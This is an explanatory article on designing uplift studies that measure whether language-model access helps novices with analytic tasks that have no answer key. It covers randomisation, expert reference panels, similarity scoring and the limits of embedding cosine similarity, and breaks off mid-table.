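# Measuring whether a language model helps novices with analytic tasks that have no answer key

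## What an uplift study measures, and why some tasks have no answer key

An uplift study is an experiment on people working with a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Researchers recruit participants, give some of them access to the model, leave the rest with ordinary tools such as a search engine, and set everyone the same task. If the people with the model do better, the size of the gap is the uplift. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines the method as measuring how far access to a model, or use of one, changes human performance relative to a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it. Governments and AI developers want this evidence because they can learn little from a model's scores on standard tests about what a person can do with it. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with the people running them. Six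 dealt mainly with biology or biological risk, and others with fields such as software engineering, cybersecurity and medicine.

Uplift is the difference that access to a model makes to people's performance on a task, compared with stated alternative tools. The difference can be zero or negative. Paskov and colleagues call the name "uplift study" a misnomer, since some of these experiments find no improvement. Organisations also use the word "uplift" in conflicting ways. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the UK AI Safety Institute has used it for help given to people with harmful aims, while OpenAI has used it for the change from one model version to the next. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) also write about harm, and they count only the gain beyond what conventional tools already make possible.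 The definition above keeps that comparison but also covers harmless tasks. The participants with access to the model form the model arm, and those with only the alternative tools form the comparison arm. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend also collecting answers from the model working alone, so that researchers can tell whether a good result needed the person.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues ran a study of this sort on 1,174 adults in Argentina (*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, 2026). Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss, read several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. Some had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in the same window. Access to the assistant raised the average score by 1.242 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) among participants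 with less education and by 0.834 among those with more.

### Random assignment

If a researcher skipped the experiment and compared people who already use a language model with people who do not, the two groups would also differ in other ways. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a difference among customer-service agents at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, who could use or ignore an AI assistant's suggestions. Agents with lower customer ratings beforehand tended to use the assistant more, so a researcher who simply compared heavy with light users would have blamed it for a weakness those agents already had.

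Some notation makes the problem exact. Write Y(1) for the score a participant would get with access and Y(0) for the score the same participant would get without it. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), and nobody can observe it, because each person meets the task under one condition only. When people choose for themselves, the gap between the average user and the average non-user has two parts:

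gap = average of Y(1) − Y(0) among users + (average Y(0) among users − average Y(0) among non-users)

The part in brackets is a difference that would exist even if no one had built the model. The case for reading the result causally rests entirely on using a random draw to decide who gets access. The draw is unrelated to anyone's skill, schooling or keenness, so the bracketed part is zero on average and the gap between the arms estimates the average effect of access.

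Random assignment balances the arms only on average. A single draw can put the better analysts in one arm by luck, and this is more likely in small studies. The causal reading also requires that control participants not use a language model. A control patient in a drug trial can rarely get the drug, but a participant with a phone can open a chatbot in seconds, and one practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expects more cheating for this reason. Researchers also cannot hide from participants which arm they are in, so the estimate includes the effect of people's expectations of the model as well as its actual help.

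### Offered access and actual use

Random assignment determines who may use the model, but some people with access don't use it, and some assigned to go without it get access anyway. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), permission to use AI while learning raised the share of students who used any from 1% to about 62%, so more than a third of the students with permission did not use it. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes an experiment with randomly assigned licences for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Over 90% of the workers with access tried it at least once, but many did not use it regularly, and some workers in the control group obtained licences.

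Researchers can respond by comparing everyone assigned to one arm with everyone assigned to the other, whatever they went on to do. Statisticians call the result the intention-to-treat effect, and it is the effect of *offering* access. To get at the effect of *use*, it is tempting to keep only the people in the model arm who opened the chat window, but those people selected themselves, and the bracket in the equation above comes straight back. The usual remedy is a division:

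effect of use = difference in average outcome between the arms ÷ difference in rate of use between the arms

If access has no effect on people who don't use the model, the people who do use it must account for the whole difference. Ni and colleagues report the effects of both access and use. Alibaba randomly gave 2,895 of 5,940 agents the assistant for four weeks; 17.9% of those agents never used a suggestion, and 6.2% used one in every chat. Access cut the time needed to identify a customer's problem by 7.9%, and going from no use to use in every chat cut it by 27.6%. These figures are consistent, because agents with access used suggestions in 28.7% of their chats on an average day, and 7.9 divided by 0.287 is about 27.5.

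The division assumes that assignment is random, that access raises use and never lowers it, and that access affects results only through use. Ni and colleagues checked the last assumption by looking at agents who had the assistant but never used it, and found no significant effect on them. The assumption seems less safe for novices facing a long task. Someone who knows that a model is available may work less hard early on, expecting it to help later, and then run out of time before using it. Even if all three assumptions hold, the estimate describes only people whose use rose because they had access.

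*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends comparing participants by assignment as the main analysis and estimating the effect of use as a check. This fits the meaning of uplift, because a model that novices ignore gives them none, however good its answers would have been. Under the guidelines' test for loose claims, a sound claim specifies the population and task, the kind of access, the size of the change with its uncertainty, the human outcome, the comparison and the period.

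### Four ways to lack an answer key

All of this assumes that researchers can score what participants hand in. They can score a programming exercise by running the code against tests, and a quiz by checking it against the key. In an analytic task, a person weighs incomplete or conflicting evidence to reach a judgement, such as an estimate, a ranking or a recommendation, that neither a lookup nor a fixed procedure can settle. The Argentine exercise was analytic in this sense, but Cruces and colleagues wrote the scenario themselves, so they could build a root cause into it. They later asked participants to name that cause.

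Nobody wrote real cases with a correct answer in mind. For many of them, researchers lack ground truth, a correct answer established independently of anyone's opinion. Ground truth can be missing for different reasons, and the reason determines whether it makes sense to call an answer accurate at all.

Some tasks have no answer key because they ask about events that have not happened yet. *Quantifying the contributions of climate change and adaptation to mortality* projects 6,192 deaths in France if the weather of the 2003 heatwave returns once global warming has reached 1.5 °C. If such a summer comes, statisticians will be able to compare the actual death toll with the projection. Accuracy has its ordinary meaning here, and the only problem is that an experiment has to report its results long before then.

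Waiting does not reveal what a past programme achieved, because the answer depends on what would have happened without it. France set up a national heat prevention plan in 2004, after a heatwave the year before had caused around 14,800 excess deaths. The plan's first serious test came in July 2006. Pascal, Le Tertre and Saoudi (2012), in *Quantification of the heat wave effect on mortality in nine French cities*, cite a national model which implied 6,452 excess deaths under the conditions before 2003; the number observed was about 2,100. They do not credit the plan with the whole difference, because the population had also grown more aware of heat and other factors affect mortality. They estimated that the risk of death fell by 3.3% on the days when authorities activated the plan, with a confidence interval from a 10.3% fall to a 4.4% rise.

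Better data reduce the uncertainty but don't remove it. In *The effectiveness of heat prevention plans in reducing heat-related mortality across Europe*, Urban, Huber and colleagues (2025) compared deaths under the plans with a modelled scenario without them, using data from 102 locations in 14 countries. They estimated that the plans reduced deaths from extreme heat by 25.2%, averting 14,551 deaths, with an interval from 10,118 to 19,072. When they excluded the summer of 2003, the estimated reduction fell to 15.2%. The French summer of 2006 happened only once, so nobody can observe its deaths both with and without a heat plan. An uplift study likewise can't observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same person, but it can randomise many people and compare averages.

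An answer to such a question is accurate or inaccurate if there is a fact about how many people would have died otherwise, and most analysts work as though there is. But no one can check an individual answer against that fact, and experts' answers can differ widely. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* estimates that vaccines prevented 14.4 million COVID-19 deaths in that year. HealthDay (2025) reports a later calculation by John Ioannidis and colleagues of a little over 2.5 million for the whole period up to October 2024, less than a fifth as many deaths over a much longer time.

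A third kind of answer already exists, but the analyst can't get it. Between June 1940 and September 1942, Allied intelligence put German tank production at around 1,400 a month. Statisticians who worked from the serial numbers on captured tanks put it at 246. After the war the Allies obtained the German production records, which showed 245. There was a correct answer all along, but nobody on the Allied side could have graded the two estimates against it in 1942. Anyone who had scored novices by their closeness to the intelligence estimate would have rewarded answers nearly six times too high. Analysts today are in the same position when the answer is a trade secret or in a classified file.

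Finally, some questions would stay open even if every fact were known. Whether a city should spend its next million on cooled public rooms or on visits to frail residents depends partly on how it values a year of life at 30 against one at 85. Ranking the parts of a heat plan is also partly a matter of convention. *Lethal Heat and Humidity Events* lists isolating single components among the hard problems in evaluating these plans, and some components work only in combination. A warning saves nobody unless someone acts on it, so there is no purely factual way to decide how much credit the warning deserves. Urban and colleagues scored each country's plan using 22 experts' judgments of how important various actions were, but found little evidence that plans with higher scores protected people better. They suspect that the scores may not match what local authorities did, so the result does not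 show that the experts were wrong. It makes little sense to call a whole recommendation "accurate", though single statements within it can be true or false.

When a task has no answer key, researchers usually use a surrogate outcome, something they measure in place of the outcome they care about. They can use a similarity score, which measures how close a participant's answer comes to a reference answer from experts. They can also use rubric grading, in which judges score the work against written criteria without requiring it to match any one answer. If the correct answer exists but is not yet known or is being withheld, researchers can also store participants' answers and score them when it becomes available.

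### An invented study

The choices are easier to follow in a single case, so the worked examples come from one hypothetical study with made-up data.

Twenty-four novices are randomly assigned to two arms of twelve. A novice is a person without training or experience in the domain of the task, here the evaluation of public programmes, whatever their skill with AI. The study is small compared with those that Paskov and colleagues discussed, which had a median of 110 participants. Both arms get a case file, web search and a spreadsheet, and the model arm also gets a language model. Each novice works on four past public programmes for 90 minutes each: a national heat plan, a motorcycle-helmet law, a measles vaccination campaign and a distribution of bed nets against malaria. Five experts work on the same four cases.

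For every programme a participant hands in three things, and each lacks an answer key for its own reason.

| What the participant hands in | In the heat-plan case | Why it has no answer key |
|---|---|---|
| An estimate of the deaths the programme averted | One number for the years since the plan began | Nobody can observe those years without the plan |
| A ranking of the programme's components by effect | Warnings, visits to vulnerable people, extra hospital staff and broadcast advice, in order | The same, and some components work only together |
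| A one-page memo | An assessment, for an official, of how well the plan worked and why | Several assessments are defensible, though single statements can be wrong |

The main comparison groups novices by the arm they were randomly assigned to, so a novice in the model arm who never opens the chat window still counts as part of it.

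## Who counts as an expert, and how a reference answer is made

Every similarity score depends on whose answer is the reference, and in the invented study five experts supply that answer. Nobody knows how many deaths the heat plan averted, so researchers can't choose the experts by checking who has estimated such numbers correctly before. They have to rely on other signs of expertise, all of which can be misleading.

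### Choosing experts without a track record

People usually identify experts by their qualifications, experience and reputation. Wintle, Fidler and colleagues use the term "social expectation hypothesis" for the idea that more highly regarded and more experienced experts give better advice. There is reason to doubt this hypothesis for tasks without an answer key. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, argue that experience produces expertise only if it brings immediate, accurate feedback, which requires a predictable task. Weather forecasters learn within a day whether it rained, and *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* lists them among the professionals whose judgments have proved strikingly accurate. Someone who has evaluated heat plans for twenty years has never learned how many deaths a plan averted. That person is worth inviting because they know the data and the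 common mistakes. But their estimates may be no better than they were in the first year.

Researchers can create a partial track record with questions that have known answers. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, weights experts by their performance on such calibration questions, which come from the experts' own field. In the invented study, candidates might give a low, a middle and a high estimate of how many people died in a given region in a given August, before the organisers look up the official count. Giving all experts equal weight makes sense if differences in their past performance are luck, an assumption that Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, call the Random Expert Hypothesis. In *Wisdom or Madness* (2025), Cooke reports evidence against it. Differences between experts persist, and weighting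 by performance beats equal weighting even on questions that weren't used to set the weights. But a good score on death counts doesn't guarantee good reasoning about what would have happened without a heat plan.

In 1974, the psychologist Hillel Einhorn proposed that experts should agree with one another, a test of expertise that doesn't require known answers. If a case has one correct answer, a group whose members disagree widely must include people who are wrong, so agreement is necessary for expertise. This argument applies to the estimate of deaths averted if "agree" means "give similar estimates". It applies poorly to the memo, because two good evaluators can defend different assessments of the same plan.

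Experts can agree on a wrong answer, so agreement alone doesn't show that a reference answer is correct. Cooke tested this on 40 panels, with 698 experts and 586 quantities whose true values later became known, and found that agreement did not predict how well a panel performed. In panels that were accurate overall, experts who were right and wrong on the same quantities as their colleagues tended to be the better ones, but in inaccurate panels they tended to be the worse ones. A researcher without ground truth can't tell which kind of panel they have recruited.

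### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

David Weiss and James Shanteau looked for signs of expertise in the answers of one person. In *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003) they argue that an expert must do two things: respond differently to different cases, and respond similarly to similar ones. They combine the two in a ratio, the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index:

CWS = discrimination ÷ inconsistency

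To compute it, a researcher has each person judge several cases at least twice. Discrimination is the variance between a person's judgments of different cases, and inconsistency is the variance between their repeated judgments of the same case. Suppose three analysts rate the effectiveness of three programmes from 0 to 100 and rate them again a month later.

| Analyst | Heat plan | Helmet law | Measles campaign | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
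|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 30 | 50, 40 | 70, 90 | 1,550 | 100 | 15.5 |
| B | 40, 60 | 50, 40 | 65, 45 | 50 | 150 | 0.3 |
| C | 90, 80 | 50, 50 | 20, 10 | 2,450 | 33 | 73.5 |

Analyst A's average ratings are 25, 45 and 80, with an overall average of 50. The squared distances from 50 are 625, 25 and 900. Multiplying their sum by the two ratings per case and dividing by one less than the number of cases gives 1,550. The squared distances between each rating and the average for its case add up to 300, and dividing by the three cases gives an inconsistency of 100. Analyst B hardly separates the programmes and contradicts the earlier ratings, so the index is a good reason to leave B off the panel.

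Analyst C has by far the highest score, but C could have earned it just by giving higher ratings to programmes with bigger budgets. The index measures only how regularly C applies a rule, not whether the rule tracks deaths averted. A low score is therefore better evidence against an analyst than a high score is in their favour.

The index also needs repeated cases, but anyone who has spent 90 minutes on a national heat plan will recognise it the second time and may just remember the first answer. The index does not always separate people as expected, either. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in various weather scenarios. The groups' scores did not differ significantly, and flight experience was unrelated to the score. Without correct answers, it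 is hard to tell whether the index missed a real difference in skill or flying had not made the pilots better at this task.

The invented study could reasonably require experts to have published evaluations of public programmes, exclude anyone who worked on the four cases, and use calibration questions to screen out people whose estimates are badly off. The organisers should also look for experts trained in different methods.

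### One expert, an independent panel or a Delphi panel

A reference answer from a single expert includes that person's idiosyncrasies, and the researcher cannot detect them from the data. If several experts answer separately, the researcher can average their answers and measure how much they differ. The experts can also exchange views. In the Delphi technique, as Rowe and Wright (2001) describe it in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, panellists answer anonymously over several rounds. The organiser controls what they learn of one another's answers and takes the average of the final round as the group's judgment.

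Discussion can correct simple mistakes. If four experts overlook a table in the case file and the fifth points it out, everyone's next answer may improve. But the final answers are no longer independent, so they may be close because some experts deferred to others. A study that needs both a good reference answer and an accurate measure of disagreement can collect and store independent answers before starting a Delphi round.

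How much a panel improves on one expert depends on the kind of error its members make. Measuring errors in log10 units (the power to which 10 must be raised to give a number) helps because estimates of deaths averted can differ by a factor of ten. On this scale, an estimate that is double the correct value and one that is half of it are both off by 0.3.

Let t be the true value, and let expert i answer

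xᵢ = t + b + eᵢ

Here b is a bias that all the experts share and eᵢ is the expert's own error, which averages zero, has variance s² and is independent of the other experts' errors. The mean of m experts misses the truth by b plus the average of the eᵢ. Squaring that gives b², the square of the average own error, and a cross term whose expected value is zero. The average of m independent errors has variance s²/m, so

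expected squared error = s²/m + b²

Adding experts reduces the first part but not the second. With s = 0.3, one expert without bias has an expected squared error of 0.09, so a typical miss is 0.3, or a factor of 2. With five such experts, the expected squared error is 0.09/5 = 0.018, so a typical miss is 0.13, or a factor of about 1.36. The last column below adds a shared bias of 0.2, which could arise if all the experts relied on the same flawed model of summer deaths.

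| Experts | Typical miss if b = 0 | Typical miss if b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 2.0 | factor of 2.3 |
| 5 | factor of 1.4 | factor of 1.7 |
| 20 | factor of 1.2 | factor of 1.6 |
| Unlimited | none | factor of 1.6 |

Five experts provide most of the available benefit, and even three, the number in a merchandising trial discussed in the next section, would reduce the typical miss to a factor of 1.5 if there were no bias. If b is large, hiring two experts from another school would be better than hiring fifteen more from the same one. A language model that shares the experts' bias can also make the model arm look more accurate than it is.

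Real experts are less independent than the formula assumes. Cooke measured where the true value fell within each expert's stated range and found that these positions had an average correlation of 0.39 between experts. If the errors in log10 units had the same correlation, five experts would be about as informative as two independent ones, and no number of experts would be as informative as three independent ones.

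The reference answer also depends on how researchers combine the experts' answers. Suppose the five experts put the deaths averted by the heat plan at 1,000, 1,600, 2,500, 4,000 and 6,300. In log10 units these are 3.0, 3.2, 3.4, 3.6 and 3.8. Their mean is 3.4, which converts back to a log average of about 2,500. The plain average is 3,080. If the last expert mistakenly types 63,000, the plain average rises to 14,420, while the log average rises only to about 4,000 and the median stays at 2,500.

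Experts sometimes give extreme answers, which can distort a plain average. Cooke reports that across 49 panels, the plain average of the experts' middle estimates missed by an average of 1,472 times the true value. Combining the experts' full ranges of uncertainty and then taking the median reduced the average error to 3.8 times the true value with equal weights and 2.2 times with performance weights. Under plain averaging, larger panels did not have smaller errors, because each extra expert added another chance of an extreme answer.

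The researchers can combine the experts' rankings by averaging the position each expert gives to a component. They can't average five memos, so they must either compare a participant's memo with each expert's memo or use rubric grading.

### Scoring the experts against one another

To judge whether a novice's estimate that is 0.3 log units from the reference answer falls short, the researcher needs to know how far a typical expert is from the other experts. The experts' existing estimates are enough to calculate this. The researcher removes one expert's estimate, averages the remaining four, measures the distance between the removed estimate and that average, and repeats this for every expert.

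In the heat-plan example, the expert who answered 3.0 is compared with a reference of 3.5 from the other four experts, a distance of 0.5. The other experts' distances are 0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5, so the average is 0.30. Including each expert's own answer in the reference would have lowered the average to 0.24, making the experts look better because each would be partly compared with themselves. For a strictly fair comparison, the researchers should also score the novices against the same five sets of four experts and average the results.

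Realistically, a novice can get no closer to the reference answer than 0.30, the distance experts themselves achieve. Suppose that novices are 0.60 away on average in the comparison arm and 0.45 away in the model arm. The model has then closed a quarter of the distance to a perfect match, but half of the distance to expert performance.

Participants can still exceed this ceiling without being better than the experts. A panel's mean lies near the middle of expert opinion, where few individual experts are, so a novice who gives a middling estimate may come closer to it than most of them do. The ceiling also doesn't measure accuracy. When the researcher subtracts one expert's answer from the average of the others, their shared bias, b, is in both and cancels, so five experts with a large shared bias can look exactly as close to one another as five with none.

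### Partial credit in medical examinations

Medical schools have long used disagreement within expert panels to score exams. In a script concordance test, the examinee reads about a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, receives a new piece of information, and rates from −2 to +2 how much it weakens or strengthens the case for that diagnosis or treatment. An expert panel answers the same questions. The examinee's credit is the number of panel members who chose the same answer, divided by the number who chose the most popular one. *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, by Wan, Tor and Hudson, gives an example with ten experts.

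| Answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts choosing it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Credit | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 1 |

This keeps information that a single "best" answer loses, namely that two of the ten experts would have said +1. It also rewards contradictory answers. If five experts choose −1 and five choose +1, examinees get full credit for saying that a test result makes the diagnosis either less likely or more likely, but no credit for saying that it makes no difference.

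Another worry is that people can earn credit without clinical reasoning. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018) examined this in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*. Someone who always answers 0, meaning no effect, earns some credit whenever a few experts gave that answer. Wan and colleagues had students write out their reasoning to check whether credit went to those who had reasoned correctly.

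The panel's own score is also a problem, one that Deschênes, Dionne and colleagues (2023) call critical in *Examination of the Aggregate Scoring Method in a Judgment Concordance Test*. In the example above, the ten experts would average 0.77 under their own key, but 0.73 if each were scored against only the other nine. An examinee who scores 0.73 on such questions has therefore done as well as a typical expert, even though the nominal maximum is 1. Perdrix, Pinsault and Dionne (2026), in *Script concordance test issues, the trail of expert calibration*, suggest that calibrating the experts may address some of the method's weaknesses.

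The five experts in the invented study could score the rankings this way, with credit based on which component a participant puts first. But the key would be fragile. If three experts put warnings first and two put home visits first, a participant who chose home visits gets 0.67. If one of the three switches to home visits, that credit rises to 1 and the credit for warnings falls to 0.67.

### The consultants trial

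One large uplift study used working experts as its benchmark. In spring 2024, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, asked management consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) to do data science, which was outside their usual work. They randomly assigned 986 consultants to two arms; 573 began the study and 487 completed it. The model arm received access to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, and training in how to use it. The comparison arm received training in Google searches and in websites that programmers use. Each participant received two of three tasks, and the form submitted itself after 90 minutes, according to Wiles, Krayer and colleagues' *Online Appendix for Generative AI as a Temporary Exoskeleton for Upskilling Knowledge Workers*. The designers built the tasks so that ChatGPT would get them wrong if a participant let it answer on its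 own.

Forty-four BCG data scientists, whom BCG describes as volunteers, also took part but did not use AI. Their average on each task is zero in the table, which shows how far below it the consultants scored.

| Task | Score | Comparison arm | Model arm | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and merge data in code | Weighted share of ten steps done correctly | 63 points below | 14 below | 49 |
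| Interpret statistics | Share of available points | 32 below | 12 below | 20 |
| Build a predictive model | Distance to the nearest data scientist's answer | 43 below | 26 below | 17 |

The uplift was large on all three tasks, but the model arm still scored below the experts on each. On coding, the first version of the study could not rule out that the model arm had matched the data scientists. The newer version, *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, rejects the hypothesis that consultants with ChatGPT performed as well as the experts. Some consultants in the model arm already coded comfortably, so they were hardly novices. They came within 5 points of the data scientists on coding and statistics but stayed 20 points behind on prediction. Afterwards, without ChatGPT, the model arm answered technical questions no better than the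 comparison arm.

Only the prediction task lacked an answer key. Participants rated how predictable each of a set of international football matches had been. Because many models are valid, Wiles and colleagues compared each consultant's ratings with those of the data scientist who came closest. A score of zero means an exact match with one of the data scientists. The data scientists themselves were guaranteed to score zero, because each was compared with a set that included their own answer. A forty-fifth data scientist, compared with the same 44, would almost certainly have scored below zero.

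The 26-point gap therefore includes both the consultants' shortfall and the ordinary disagreement between data scientists, and the published scores don't separate them. Comparing each data scientist with the other 43 would have done so. The 17-point difference between the arms is unaffected, because moving the zero point shifts both arms equally.

### How to collect the experts' answers

Each expert should answer alone before any discussion, because both s²/m and the realistic ceiling assume separate answers. In the invented study, the five experts get the same materials and tools as the comparison arm.

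The experts must also work without a language model. An expert who consults one may carry its mistakes into the reference answer, and participants who copy them will then score well. For the same reason, researchers shouldn't use a model's answers in place of missing panel members. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts in Security Surveys* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from security professionals with those of several models, including GPT-4o, playing that role. The models' answers were consistent with one another but varied less than the professionals' and clustered towards the middle of the scale. Adding such answers to a panel would make s look smaller than it is and set a ceiling that no human expert could reach.

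The experts should have the same time limit as the participants, here 90 minutes per programme. Deschênes and colleagues describe the same rule for concordance tests, where the panel takes the test under the same conditions as the examinees. An expert given a week might produce a better estimate, but the gap between it and a novice's estimate would partly reflect the extra time. If the organisers also want that better estimate, they can collect the expert's 90-minute answer first and then let the expert keep working.

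The organisers have to choose the experts, collect their answers and set the rule for combining them before anyone sees the participants' work. A researcher who already knows that the model arm's estimates cluster around 4,000 can find a plausible reason to drop the expert who said 1,000, or to replace the median with a mean. The organisers can remove that temptation by recording all three in a dated file before the first novice starts.

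## How closeness to an expert answer is computed

After collecting the experts' answers, researchers need a rule for expressing the gap between a participant's answer and the reference answer as a number. The rule depends on the type of answer. Simple arithmetic is enough for an estimate of deaths averted, but a one-page memo is much harder to score, and most problems with similarity scores arise when the answers are prose.

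### Numbers, rankings and selections

For quantities such as deaths averted, researchers can use the absolute distance in log10 units:

log distance = |log₁₀(participant's estimate) − log₁₀(reference answer)|

The experts' log average for the heat plan is about 2,500. Answers of 5,000 and 1,250 are each off by a factor of two, so both get a distance of 0.30. Plain subtraction would rank 250 above 5,000, because 250 misses by 2,250 and 5,000 misses by 2,500, even though 250 is ten times too low.

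A novice may well conclude that the plan saved nobody, but zero has no logarithm. Researchers can therefore count every answer below some floor as equal to the floor. They need to pick the floor before they see the answers, because it affects the result. A novice who wrote zero gets a distance of 2.4 with a floor of 10 and 3.4 with a floor of 1. With one such answer in an arm of twelve, the choice of floor moves the average by 0.08, more than half of the 0.15 gap between the arms in the earlier example. Keeping the sign of each error is also useful, since the absolute distance can't show whether the model pushes everyone towards higher numbers.

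For rankings, Kendall's tau compares the order of every pair of items:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Four components of a heat plan make six pairs. Suppose the experts' order is warnings, home visits, hospital staff, broadcast advice, and a novice swaps the first two. The two rankings agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Identical rankings score 1, reversed ones score −1, and random guesses average 0. But a random guess scores at least 0.67 one time in six, because 4 of the 24 possible orders do. A single ranking of four items is therefore weak evidence of a novice's skill, and researchers should average tau over the four programmes. Tau also gives a swap at the bottom the same weight as a swap at the top, which may not suit an official who can afford only one component.

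In some tasks, participants select items from a list. Suppose they are also given ten factors and tick the ones that an evaluation of the heat plan should adjust for. The experts tick temperature, humidity, age and air pollution, and a novice ticks temperature, air pollution and school holidays. The edit distance is the number of additions and removals needed to turn the novice's selection into the experts'. Here it is 3, because school holidays must be removed and humidity and age added. To get a similarity score between 0 and 1, researchers can divide the edit distance by the number of different factors ticked by either side and subtract the result from 1, which gives 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

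The division can change which novice ranks closer to the expert. A novice who ticks nothing is 4 edits away from the expert answer, while one who ticks two right factors and three wrong ones is 5 edits away. After the division, the first novice scores 0 and the second 0.29.

### A checklist of expert points

Researchers can score a memo by counting how many of the experts' points it includes. They split the five expert memos into separate points, merge the duplicates and keep, say, every point that at least two experts made. One such point might be that people had grown more wary of heat after 2003, so the plan can't explain the whole fall in deaths. If eight points remain and a novice's memo includes five, it scores 5/8, or 0.63.

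A coder should tick a point only if the memo argues it in the same direction as the experts did. A memo that attributes the whole fall to the plan gets no tick, even though it mentions the same facts. The organisers should write the list of points before they read any novice's memo. They can find the highest realistic score by scoring each expert's answer against the points made by the other four.

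A checklist gives no credit for a good point that no expert made. Longer memos have more chances to match a point on it, which is one reason to enforce the one-page limit. People also have to read every memo, so researchers with a thousand texts turn to software.

### Text embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred to a few thousand, that represents a text. Software called an embedding model, or encoder, produces it. The model splits the text into words and pieces of words and gives each one a starting list of numbers. A neural network then adjusts each list based on the surrounding text, so that "plan" in "heat plan" ends up with different numbers from "plan" in "floor plan". The model then combines all the lists into one, often by averaging them.

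The numbers come from training. Developers typically show the model pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer or two versions of one sentence, alongside texts that don't. They adjust the model until it gives matching texts similar lists of numbers. People usually can't interpret the individual numbers.

If the list is a set of coordinates, each text is an arrow from the origin, and two texts are similar if their arrows point the same way. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

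cosine similarity = (A · B) ÷ (length of A × length of B)

A · B is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists. If each text had only two numbers, with the expert's memo at (3, 4) and a novice's memo at (4, 3), A · B would be 12 + 12 = 24. Both arrows have length 5, so the similarity would be 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. A memo at (6, 8) would score exactly 1 because only direction counts, and one at (4, −3) would score 0.

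The formula allows values from −1 to 1. *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025), a paper on automated grading of students' answers, notes that in practice embeddings of texts score between 0 and 1. The scale depends on the encoder, so a score of 0.79 does not mean 79% agreement. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, measured the similarity of random pairs of comments from two political forums on Reddit. The average was 0.92 with one encoder, 0.52 with another and 0.11 with a third. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved for some simpler, linear models that technical choices in training can make the values arbitrary.

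The bigger problem is that an embedding reflects everything about a text at once. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, divide it into a part c, which carries what the researcher wants to measure, and a part z, which carries the rest, such as topic, style and length. Even if the two parts never mixed, the similarity of texts 1 and 2 would be

(c₁ · c₂ + z₁ · z₂) ÷ (length of text 1's arrow × length of text 2's arrow)

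Suppose c has length 1 and z has length 3 in both texts, so each whole arrow has a squared length of 1 + 9 = 10. Two memos on the same topic in the same style have z₁ · z₂ = 9. Their similarity is (1 + 9)/10 = 1 if their judgements match perfectly, 0.9 if the judgements are unrelated, and still 0.8 if they are exact opposites.

Real encoders give high similarity scores to texts with opposite meanings. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) gives the example of a sentence that scored 0.82 with its paraphrase and 0.94 with its negation. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, tested this on 875 opinions. For each opinion, they had GPT-4o write one text that agreed with it in different words and another that disagreed but kept its wording. The best of four common encoders placed the agreeing text closer to the original 48% of the time,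 which is no better than chance. The other three did so 27%, 8% and 6% of the time. An official who reads that the heat plan worked will act differently from one who reads that it didn't, yet an encoder could score the two memos as very similar.

### The merchandising trial

*Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) reports on an uplift study that used cosine similarity. Researchers at OpenAI and Bocconi University in Milan ran the study in autumn 2025 with 1,053 first-year students in 13 classes of the same management course. The students read a case about the university's merchandise shop and wrote roughly 180 words of advice on how to make its alumni more aware of the merchandise and more likely to buy it.

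The trial tested two treatments separately and together (a 2×2 design). One was access to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, in a separate browser tab. The other was a short training game in causal reasoning, in which students practised setting out a chain of causes, explaining why each link holds and stating when it would fail. Students without the training answered the same questions with no lessons or feedback. 249 students got neither treatment, 256 got the training, 197 got ChatGPT and 351 got both. The researchers assigned whole classes to treatments, so the results are less certain than if they had assigned the 1,053 students individually. According to the appendix, a session lasted about 45 minutes, including a survey and the game, but the main text lists 45 minutes for the case alone.

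The reference answers came from a marketing professor, the manager of the shop and an alumnus with relevant expertise. The researchers interviewed each one separately, without saying beforehand what the interview was about, and had them read the case and write their advice on the spot. This kept language models out of the reference answers, which averaged 208 words. Some students wrote in Italian, so the researchers compared their answers with manual translations of the reference answers.

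OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large produced the embeddings. Asirvatham and colleagues compared each student with each expert separately, so each student has three similarity scores. The table shows the effect of access for students without the causal training, adjusted for initial differences between the groups.

| Expert | Mean similarity | Standard deviation | Effect of access | Standardised effect |
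|---|---|---|---|---|
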